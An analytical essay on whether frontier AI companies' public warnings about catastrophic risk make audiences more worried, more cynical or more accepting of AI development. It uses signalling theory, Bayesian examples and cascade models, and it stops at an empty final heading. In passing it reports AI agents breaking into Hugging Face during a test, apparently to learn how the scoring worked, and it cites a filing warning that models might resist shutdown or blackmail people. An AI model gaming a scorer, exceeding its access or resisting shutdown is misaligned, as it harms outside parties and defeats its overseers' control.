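# How an AI Developer's Warnings Affect Public and Elite Beliefs About AI Risk

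## What AI companies have said about the danger of their own systems

Frontier AI companies train general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable in existence. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, lead the group in 2026, which also includes Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Since 2023, the heads of several of these companies have told legislators, journalists and investors that such models could one day cause a catastrophe, while continuing to raise money to build the next ones. People disagree about how these warnings affect audiences. The warnings may have made a fringe worry respectable, made building dangerous systems look responsible, or struck most listeners as advertising.

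In this debate, "catastrophic risk" mostly refers to loss of control and mass-casualty misuse. Loss of control means an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Mass-casualty misuse means someone uses an obedient system to kill on a large scale, for instance by having it help design a biological weapon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave each its own heading in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, alongside the seizure of power by a state or company, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very fast change.

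Warnings about jobs fall under economic disruption, but the same executives issue them, and journalists often mix them with warnings about danger. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), for example, set Amodei's remarks on white-collar job losses beside talk of AI as a dangerous technology that only a few firms can build safely. The distinction matters for measurement. Someone who tells a pollster that AI worries them may be thinking of their salary, so that answer is not evidence that a warning about bioweapons or runaway systems reached them.

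A lab warning is a public statement by a frontier AI company, or by someone speaking for it, that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. An engineer's resignation letter criticizing the company does not count, even if the wording is similar, because the engineer is not speaking for the company.

### The warnings and their requests

Lab warnings first reached a wide audience in 2023, through testimony and a joint statement. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that AI could go badly wrong and asked Congress to create an agency to license the most capable models. Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the statement, as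 did hundreds of academics, but it made no policy request. In July, Amodei told the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI could enable many more people to carry out a large-scale biological attack. He asked for a secure supply chain, a testing and auditing regime for new models, and public funding for research on how to measure them.

By 2026 Amodei had chosen the long essay as his format. He gave reporters the 38-page *The Adolescence of Technology* before its publication on 26 January, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The essay is about what he calls "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably more. He asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser when a country of 50 million such geniuses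 appears.

On loss of control, Amodei argued that AI models are unpredictable enough for some to turn destructive, which he called "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening". He rejected the argument that training must produce machines that seek power. He thought the odds of getting through safely were good if people acted decisively, and he asked for limited rules now and stronger ones if stronger evidence arrived. He described the essay as an attempt "to jolt people awake".

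In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark used internal data to discuss the danger of recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. They reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. They wrote that full self-improvement had not arrived and might not, but that if it did, the occasional misbehaviour of present models could compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, with a way to verify that everyone had complied, and they expected Anthropic to join such a pause if its rivals verifiably did. OpenAI had published its own concerns about self-improvement in December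 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026).

Within a week, Amodei asked for more in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He complained that legislation moves far too slowly for the technology and called for mandatory testing of models for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and thought still more aggressive regulation might be needed later.

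Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The incident coincides with much of the later evidence on public opinion.

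On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI development might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 2026). By the next day, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi newsletter).

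It seems right to count the letter as a lab warning, though some readers will have taken it for a staff revolt. The signatories were employees, but they included Amodei, and Mowshowitz recorded endorsements from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

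Some news coverage also altered the request. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stayed close to the letter's text, reporting that the employees wanted help building the means to slow AI development if necessary. Hadas Gold's report for CNN opened with staff urging the government to slow the pace. People who learned of the letter only through CNN therefore heard a stronger demand than the one the employees had signed.

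In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote, now without conditions, that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models. His first reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development across the industry since about the summer. His second was the Hugging Face attack, which hurt nobody and did little economic damage but showed him what a more capable swarm with the same faults might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

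He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) reported that Altman publicly agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. On 23 September the two men briefed the UN Security Council on the risk, according to the Associated Press.

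On 26 October, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and told investors in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) quotes that phrase near the top. Anthropic also wrote that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly.

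US law requires a company selling shares to disclose what could harm the investment, and its lawyers have strong reason to include every risk. The filing is therefore weaker evidence of an intent to persuade than any of the essays. Still, its risk section is long. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026) compares Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors with SpaceX's 38. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words, more than four times Meta's 15,600. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and is not accused of endangering humanity, used 50,400.

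OpenAI and Amodei both published again on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which would be loosened as safeguards improve. They warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked for shared thresholds of this kind eight days earlier.

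Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five elements:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- pacing of the frontier as a whole.

He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend). Lotz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

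AI executives' policy requests have shifted back and forth. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, while Amodei asked for light rules in January 2026 and statutory speed limits that November. Their case for continuing to build has been much more consistent. Altman and Brockman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Amodei wrote in November that stopping would be "both infeasible and undesirable", and that with the right choices the risks could be made very small. A researcher who treats the warnings as uniform will therefore average over texts that contain quite different requests, and most of those texts include reassurance as well as alarm.

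### Credibility, normalization and discounting

A lab's warning has a credibility effect when it makes the audience more inclined to believe that catastrophic AI risk is real. For example, a senator who regarded talk of AI takeover as science fiction might come to think it possible because Amodei put a date on it.

A normalization effect occurs when a lab's warning changes beliefs about the builders, so that people become more inclined to see these companies' building of such systems as acceptable, responsible or inevitable. An investor may read Anthropic's filing and be no more frightened than before, but more convinced that somebody will build these systems and that a company so frank about the danger is a good candidate.

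Discounting means treating a warning as weak evidence because the speaker seems to gain from giving it. Listeners differ on what they think the speaker gains. Alberto observed in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some American readers took the September essay for marketing ahead of the share sale. He also quoted the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which saw the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly. Amodei acknowledged in September that the company's warnings had led people to accuse it of hype and of seeking rules that suit it.

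All of these effects can occur at once in different audiences. Axios's reporters wrote, for example, that talk of danger works as a fundraising message and frightens consumers. The effects can also occur in the same person, who may come to believe that AI could kill millions and conclude that the careful company should develop it first. Discounting is harder to combine with a credibility effect because it means giving the warning less weight, but it is seldom total. A listener who suspects a sales pitch may still be slightly persuaded. An unchanged survey average could therefore mean that nobody reacted, or that one group grew more worried while another grew more cynical.

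### Messaging as a separate channel, and what would have happened anyway

Companies also shape opinion through their products, research and lobbying. Someone who watches Claude finish a week of programming in an afternoon learns something about AI that he hadn't learned from reading essays. Technical papers reach specialists, and lobbyists talk to officials about particular bills, mostly out of public view. Messaging, meaning what a company says in public, deserves separate treatment because a company could change it without changing the rest. Anthropic could sell the same models, publish the same research and support the same bills without its chief executive ever writing about a captured internet.

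In his November essay, Amodei listed three ways Anthropic hopes to lower the risk from the whole industry: other firms copy its safety techniques, its practices attract staff and push competitors to match them, and "the sharing of detailed analyses of risks with the public" improves society's oversight. The third is a prediction about what people will believe and do once they have the information, so evidence can support or weaken it.

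In practice the channels overlap. *When AI builds itself* contained both research and a warning. The November essay accompanied a six-week delay in training, so readers it impressed may have responded to the delay rather than to the writing.

A larger difficulty is that we have to compare what the audience believes with what it would have believed had the company said nothing, or something else, and many other people would still have warned about AI. An open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month halt to the training of the largest models. Two months later Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the danger. He has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. In 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind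 and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, complained in a letter covered by The Hill that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns in public. More than 50,000 people had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence by the time the AI Safety Newsletter described it in October 2025. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew a great deal of attention only days before Amodei's September essay.

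Suppose that 40 percent of adults would think an AI catastrophe plausible after hearing only from academics, former employees and the news about Hugging Face, and that 43 percent would think so if the companies had also warned of it. The credibility effect would be three points. Anyone who compared the 43 percent with a 2022 poll would credit the companies with a rise that mostly had other causes.

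The effect of Anthropic's warnings also depends on what they are compared with. If Anthropic had said nothing, other people would have kept warning about AI much as before. If it had told the public that its models were safe, it would have contradicted those people, and some of the public would presumably have believed it. The same essay can therefore have a small effect compared with silence and a large one compared with reassurance. Critics who call the warnings superfluous and defenders who call them brave may be making different comparisons.

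The effect of the companies' warnings is also hard to separate from the effect of warnings from others, because the companies supply part of the material that others use. Academics and chief executives signed the 2023 extinction statement together. Hugging Face itself reported the July break-in, but the public account of what the agents were doing relied heavily on OpenAI's disclosure and METR's investigation. In September 2026, about a week before Amodei's essay, the New York State Assembly posted a letter in which state lawmakers called the models' behaviour "a warning shot to us all". Events had alarmed them, but their proposed remedy, coordinated action to "pace the frontier of AI development", closely matched the wording of the July letter that OpenAI had helped to write.

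## Why a builder's warning might be believed, discounted or taken as permission

Few people who hear Amodei warn that AI agents could take over the internet can check whether he is right, but they can ask why he is saying it. If his interests fully explain the warning, he would have given it whether or not it was true, so it is no evidence about AI. If he seems to be speaking against his interests, the most likely explanation is that he believes what he is saying.

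In 1978, the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied how people judge a speaker's reasons for taking a position. Lumen Learning, a publisher of online textbooks, uses their work to explain why an expert witness may fail to persuade people who know that the lawyers are paying him. Listeners give more credit to a speaker who defends an opinion in front of someone who rejects it, because conviction seems to be the only reason he would do so. Eagly and her colleagues also distinguished reporting bias, where a speaker knows the truth but has a reason to say something else, from knowledge bias, where a speaker says what he thinks but his background has distorted his view.

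Speaking against one's interest only reduces the suspicion of reporting bias, meaning that the speaker is misstating what they believe. A company that recruits people who already fear AI may overstate the danger in good faith, so a listener could believe Amodei is honest and still think his estimate of the risk is too high.

It is also unclear whether a lab's warning goes against the lab's own interests. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that tobacco and energy executives typically played down the risks of their industries. People who have those industries in mind will find Amodei's warnings surprising and therefore more believable, while people who think fear attracts investors will see them as advertising.

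People may discount a warning less as time passes. Hovland and Weiss (1951) compared how arguments from more and less credible sources changed people's opinions, immediately and later. Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect* reports that people at first moved further towards a credible author's view, but that after four weeks the author's credibility no longer mattered. One explanation is that people remember a claim for longer than they remember their reasons for distrusting it. A reader who dismissed the September essay as a sales pitch might by October recall only its claim that AI could seize the internet. But Amodei warns so often that people have little time to forget who is speaking.

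### Cheap talk and costly signals

The economists Sobel and Crawford (1982) studied the same problem mathematically in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, a sender knows something and a receiver must act on what the sender says. The sender's messages are cheap talk, which *Signaling Games* (2007) defines as messages that do not directly affect the players' preferences. The sender therefore faces no direct penalty for lying, and the receiver knows this. Sobel and Crawford showed that the sender divides the range of possibilities into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. The receiver learns more when the two sides want similar things.

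Suppose the danger from AI is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The public wants its estimate to match the true number. The company knows the number but wants the public's estimate to be 0.1 too high, perhaps because alarm brings regulation it likes. Exact reports cannot work, because the company would add 0.1, the public would learn to subtract it, and the company would then add more.

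The company can credibly send two vague messages, "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The public responds to "low" with an estimate of 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the true number is exactly 0.3, the company would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching messages. It prefers "low" below 0.3 and "high" above, so it has no reason to lie. If it wanted the public's estimate to be 0.25 or more too high, its messages would carry no information, an outcome economists call babbling.

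MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) shows that full disclosure is possible when interests coincide, but only babbling, which conveys no information, is possible when they are directly opposed. AI companies and the public are somewhere between these extremes. Neither wants a catastrophe, but they may want different rules, and they disagree about who should bear the cost. The theory therefore allows for warnings that are vague but still informative. It also assumes that the public knows the direction and size of the company's bias, and people disagree about both in Anthropic's case.

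A company's record of accurate warnings can make a new one more believable. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a paper on how AI models report their confidence, summarizes later work by Sobel and notes that a sender who deals repeatedly with the same receiver may be more honest in order to build credibility. An insincere company has that incentive too, so years of accurate warnings are reassuring but don't prove that the company is sincere.

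Some statements are also harder to fake than others. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie, at the other. Amodei's forecasts are close to the cheap-talk end because nobody can check them yet. Anthropic's share filing is further from that end because a company that misleads investors risks legal penalties, although these mainly discourage it from leaving risks out.

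A company can also back its words with a costly signal, an act that only a sincere company would find worthwhile. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and said it was too dangerous to release to the general public. Anthropic presumably gave up some sales, but Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft got access, along with $100 million in usage credits, to find and repair security flaws. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security work. The restricted release is weak evidence of sincerity, because a company that cared only about sales might well have given its largest potential customers a free trial. The six-week training delay that Amodei announced in November looks more like a costly signal, though outsiders cannot easily tell how long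 the work would have taken anyway.

### How much a warning should change a listener's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief based on evidence, can roughly quantify this. The numbers below are invented, but they show which assumptions matter.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the risk from AI is high, and that a company may be either sincere or strategic. A sincere company has a 90 percent chance of warning if the risk is high and a 30 percent chance if it is low. A strategic company has an 80 percent chance of warning either way, because it expects to gain from warning.

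If she is 80 percent confident that the company is sincere, she expects a warning with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.88 when the risk is high, and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40 when it is low. After hearing one, her belief that the risk is high becomes

(0.2 × 0.88) / (0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.40) ≈ 0.35.

If she starts only 20 percent confident that the company is sincere, the same warning takes her from 20 percent to about 23 percent.

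The company also keeps building. Suppose a sincere company would keep building with probability 0.5 if the risk were high and 0.9 if it were low, while a strategic company always would. Suppose too that, for a given kind of company and level of risk, warning and building are independent. After hearing the warning and seeing the company keep building, the trusting listener ends up near 26 percent.

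| Initial confidence that the company is sincere | Belief in high risk after the warning | Belief after the warning and continued building |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 35% | 26% |
| 20% | 23% | 21% |

Her confidence in the company also drops, from 80 percent to about 68 percent after the warning, because with these numbers strategic companies warn more often than sincere ones. It falls to about 60 percent once she takes the building into account. A listener can therefore become more worried about AI and more suspicious of Anthropic for the same reason.

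The result for the distrustful listener depends heavily on how often she thinks a strategic company would warn. If she thought warnings drove customers away, and that a strategic company would therefore give one with a probability of only 0.2, her belief would rise to about 28 percent instead of 23. As with other statements against interest, a warning persuades most when a strategic company would rarely give it.

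The drop from 35 to 26 percent depends on the assumption that high risk makes a sincere company much less likely to build. Amodei rejects that assumption. He thinks stopping is infeasible, so a company that fully believed in the danger might build anyway. If the listener agrees, and puts the sincere company's probability of building at 0.9 whatever the risk, her belief returns to about 35 percent. But she also accepts that a responsible company can build something it considers very dangerous. The argument that makes the warning credible again is also an argument for building, which is one reason to expect credibility and normalization effects to appear together.

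In this example, silence from a trusted company would lower belief in high risk to about 5 percent, because a sincere company usually warns when the risk is high. Compared with silence, the warning raises belief by about 30 points rather than 15. Few real listeners notice when a company says nothing, so the true difference is probably much smaller.

### Danger as a sign of power

A developer who warns that its model could help someone make a bioweapon is also claiming that the model is very good at biology, and an investor may pay more attention to that claim than to the danger. Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy* describes investors who urge founders to present their products as ambitiously as possible to win funding. A founder's warning that his product might end civilization meets that request because it implies that the product is extremely powerful.

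Officials may draw a similar conclusion about rival countries. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the most powerful AI systems might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". A reader could take this as a reason to restrict these systems or to get them before China does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday feeds such a race between nations and helps technology companies by encouraging investment.

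Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for the claim about investment. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was the simpler explanation because it attracted money, and the faster development that followed made people worry. That is plausible for the industry as a whole, but it doesn't show whether a particular investor, choosing between companies after ChatGPT, was drawn to the one that described its product as dangerous.

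### How a warning might make building acceptable

People often judge whether something is acceptable by watching what others do. *Attitude change* (Wood, 2000) describes a long-standing distinction between informational influence, where people treat what others tell them as evidence about reality, and normative influence, where they conform to what others expect. Both could apply here. A senator may reason that Anthropic's staff know the danger better than he does, so building AI must be reasonable if they still work there. A young engineer may join a frontier company because the people he admires think well of it, whatever he believes about the risk.

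Warnings also help a company claim to be the responsible builder. Saying that AI could be catastrophic, and that somebody will build it regardless, makes a case for the builder who takes the danger most seriously. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that technology companies use talk of existential risk to portray themselves as focused on safety, which draws attention away from the harm they already do. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that stories about existential risk help to justify leaving control of the technology to a few people. The content of these stories can't show whether audiences draw that conclusion.

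The responsible-builder argument should help careful companies more than careless ones. But if people come to think AI is inevitable, every developer benefits, including those that never warned anyone.

Repetition may also affect how people take a warning. Lichtenberg applies the idea of the Overton window, the range of positions that politicians can safely hold, to the claim that AI could cause extinction. Ideas that people hear often enough can move from the fringe to the mainstream. Amodei's essays repeat the extinction claim along with the claim that his company should keep building AI, and familiarity could make both sound sensible. People might also get used to hearing about catastrophe if their own lives go on much as before.

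### Availability cascades

Besides judging a company herself, a listener hears her friends, her newspaper and her senator react to it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) described how a belief can spread through such reactions in a largely self-reinforcing way.

Kuran and Sunstein started from the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut by which people judge an event more likely if they can easily bring an example to mind. When someone voices a fear in public, others can picture it more easily and so find it more plausible. Some of them then voice it too, which makes it even easier for the next person to picture. Kuran and Sunstein called this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade.

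In what Kuran and Sunstein called an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject sensibly take other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. In a reputational cascade, people say what they think others want to hear, whatever they privately believe. The two usually reinforce each other, and a striking event generally triggers them. A cascade may stay within one group, such as a core of activists, and people with good information of their own may not join.

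Kuran and Sunstein used the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start cascades that serve their agendas. Their examples included corporations that publicize enormous punitive damages awards to build support for limits on lawsuits, and environmental groups that draw attention to disasters such as Three Mile Island. These campaigners may be selfish, altruistic or both. Kuran and Sunstein thought such campaigns often do good by exposing neglected problems, but sometimes do great harm by frightening people about something minor.

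Amodei fits the description of an availability entrepreneur, since he said that he wanted to jolt people awake. But the clearest candidate for a cascade in AI began with Jacob Coxon, who had just left Amodei's company. Lichtenberg reported that Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million views within days. Earlier resignation posts had made broadly similar arguments to much smaller audiences. Jan Leike made nearly the same complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached about a million.

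Lichtenberg attributes Coxon's reach partly to an audience already hostile to data centers, and notes that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. His reach is therefore poor evidence about whether he was right. Cascades also make it hard to judge how much influence the companies had. A chief executive's essay might persuade few people directly and still start a cascade that reaches millions, or it might add almost nothing to one that others had begun. Cynicism can spread the same way. If everyone in someone's circle says that the warnings are marketing, repeating the claim is an easy way to sound informed.

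### The charge of marketing and regulatory capture

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) describes it as criticism that both depends on the hype around a technology and adds to it. For example, a critic who warns that AI will soon manipulate everyone's emotions has accepted the seller's claim that AI can read emotions. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, recommended Vinsel's essay in February 2023. LeCun (2023) described criti-hype as work that magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology and mirrors the hype of its advocates.

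A lab that warns about AI is both critic and advocate, roles that belong to different people in that description. This makes the charge more serious, because the company can profit from both. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* introduced a podcast with Vinsel by suggesting that people who say a technology could ruin everyone are usually selling something.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* argues that rules written for a mythical version of AI will not protect people from the real one. But its own example shows that lawmakers can change course. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, until advocates persuaded lawmakers to focus on the harm that emotion-reading software already causes.

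In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Regulatory capture means that an industry, or a company within it, bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Sacks was responding to an essay that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published the day before. The essay called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according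 to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, described how regulatory capture would work. He argued that independent safety tests and complex compliance rules would cost Anthropic little relative to its size, but that a ten-person start-up could not afford them. Limits on open models, which anyone can download and run, would push customers towards paying Anthropic for access, he said. He compared this to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that nobody could sell a generic version.

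How far this holds depends on which companies the rules cover. A testing requirement for only the largest models would not affect most ten-person start-ups, though it would still affect a company that released a very capable open model. Miller's case is weakest on chip exports. He counted Amodei's support for export controls as part of the same self-serving plan, but also argued that the controls had given China a reason to build its own formidable chip industry. If so, that part of the plan is bad for American AI companies.

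When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, Altman called its approach "fear-based marketing". Fast Company pointed out that OpenAI soon released its own security tool and restricted access to that too. OpenAI may have done so because it had found that the danger was real, or because it had noticed that restrictions impress customers. Fast Company suspected that companies were trying to look responsible, but doubted that it was working, since fear seemed to be turning the public against AI in general.

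Some of Amodei's accusers have interests too. Sacks invests in technology companies, LeCun worked for a company that gave away open models, and Altman runs Anthropic's main rival. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his incentives should discount their accusations for the same reason.

The critics do not need to show that Amodei is lying, because one version of their charge could be true even if he is sincere. Suppose that some founders sincerely believe AI is both dangerous and enormously powerful, and that investors, recruits and officials find this belief attractive. Their companies will grow faster than those run by people who find AI useful but unremarkable. After several years, the leading companies will be full of sincere people whose warnings are also profitable.

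Amodei replied to several of these criticisms in a long post on X in August 2026, described in detail in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026). On capture, he said that Anthropic had supported policies that slow down frontier companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate power, but attributed this to the economics of building it, because models improve as companies spend more on them. He thought that open models only shift power to whoever has the most computing capacity, and that courts and other institutions could restrain the companies.

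He denied that he had been too gloomy. He said his essays gave equal weight to benefits and risks, but short clips on social media made him sound as if he were predicting disaster. He called the public's hostility to AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that went back decades, and said that "actually curing cancer" would fix it but an advertising campaign would not. Until then, he said, honesty about risk was right in itself and no worse for public trust than avoiding the subject, and perhaps better.

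His reply is stronger on regulatory capture than on honesty, because other people can check which policies Anthropic supported and whom they would have burdened. Critics of capture may be less reassured by his support for a body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. His claim about honesty is a prediction about audiences that could prove false. In Ma's summary, the post left open whether warnings help a company to raise money.

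A related accusation holds that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed this argument as a claim that such talk has four effects:

- more hype and investment;
- technology executives who dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation;
- companies that steer public discussion towards future risks;
- politicians who legislate for future AI.

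A further premise is that these effects, if they exist, draw attention away from present harms.

They rejected the claim about investment and replied that executives dominate policy debates in many industries because of their money and power. They found little evidence that companies preferred to talk about future risks. Google, for example, had publicly apologized for biased images from its Gemini model, and former OpenAI employees had accused the company of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety problems to regulators. On legislation, they noted that California's governor had vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk but signed others about deepfakes. They doubted that the amount of attention is fixed, though they allowed that some trade-offs were possible. They concluded that the distraction argument was largely unsupported.

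The paper's case is good on politicians and public attention, where it cites laws and steady public interest in AI ethics. Its case is now weaker on the companies, since Amodei alone published several long essays about future risks in 2026. One of its lead authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 call for a six-month pause. Even if the distraction argument is wrong, warnings could still normalize superintelligence, because people could pay close attention to deepfakes and still come to accept that somebody will build it.

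### Where the accounts predict different things

Several of these accounts are consistent with people becoming more worried about AI, so they are hard to tell apart by measuring worry alone. Their predictions differ more on who changes their mind, what they change it about, and which facts they learn beforehand.

| Account | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Statement against interest | A warning from Amodei raises belief in the risk more than the same words from someone who gains from alarm, especially among people who think that warnings hurt Anthropic's business. |
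| Discounting | Reminding people of the share sale shrinks the warning's effect, though the difference may fade within weeks. |
| Costly signalling | A delay or a withheld product persuades more than an essay, provided people believe that it cost the company something. |
| Conduct as evidence about risk | Reminding people that the company is still building makes them think the risk is lower. |
| Danger as a sign of power | Investors raise their estimate of what the company is worth, even if they are no more afraid than before. |
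| Normalization | People become more willing to let these companies build, even if they still believe that the risk is high. |
| Availability cascade | Belief follows the volume of discussion more closely than the quality of the argument, and experts move less than other people. If reputation is driving the cascade, people sound more alarmed in public than in anonymous surveys. |

Normalization is easy to confuse with a fall in perceived risk, because people who stop believing in the danger usually also stop objecting to the companies. Normalization is easier to identify in people who object less even though their fear has not fallen.

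## How often the companies warn and who hears them

A warning can change someone's mind only if it reaches them, whether through the essay itself, a headline or a friend. Counts of what the companies publish and how many people see it measure this exposure. Very low exposure would make a large effect on beliefs implausible, but even wide exposure wouldn't prove that the warnings change anyone's mind.

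### The vocabulary of risk

In June 2026 the Financial Times compared how often Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives had written about danger and regulation that year in official statements, social media posts and contributed articles. Anthropic and Dario Amodei used terms related to risk, regulation and safety about 5 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Sam Altman, according to Digital Today, a South Korean technology site. The comparison appeared during a dispute over whether Anthropic's warnings had helped justify a government ban on foreign access to the company's newest models.

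Digital Today also gave totals for three of the words. The ratios in the last column follow from them.

| Word | Anthropic and Amodei | OpenAI and Altman | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 336 | 30 | 11 to 1 |
| Vulnerability | 128 | 10 | 13 to 1 |
| Safeguard | 121 | 33 | 4 to 1 |

Anthropic used the three words eight times as often as OpenAI, and about seven times as often when "vulnerability" is excluded. "Vulnerability" is mostly a software term. Anthropic launched Mythos, a model that finds security flaws, that spring, and posts about it will use the word repeatedly without predicting any catastrophe.

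OpenAI's low score has more to do with what it wrote about than with how much it published. If all three words were on the newspaper's list, 73 uses at a rate of 0.6 per 1,000 imply that OpenAI and Altman wrote at least about 120,000 words. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to the general public, and every announcement of a new feature lowers its rate even when the number of warnings stays the same.

"Risk" is harder to interpret because it can refer to human extinction, a data leak or a bad investment. A word count also doesn't account for hedging, so Amodei's statement that the right choices could make the risks very small would score the same as a prediction of disaster. A company could raise its regulation score by complaining about regulation. To count lab warnings, someone would have to read and classify each passage.

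Digital Today reported only one average per company for the year so far, so its figures don't show whether Anthropic was warning more often by June than in January. The gap between the companies may also have narrowed since then, because Altman and Brockman published their own long warning about systems beyond human control that autumn.

### Views on X

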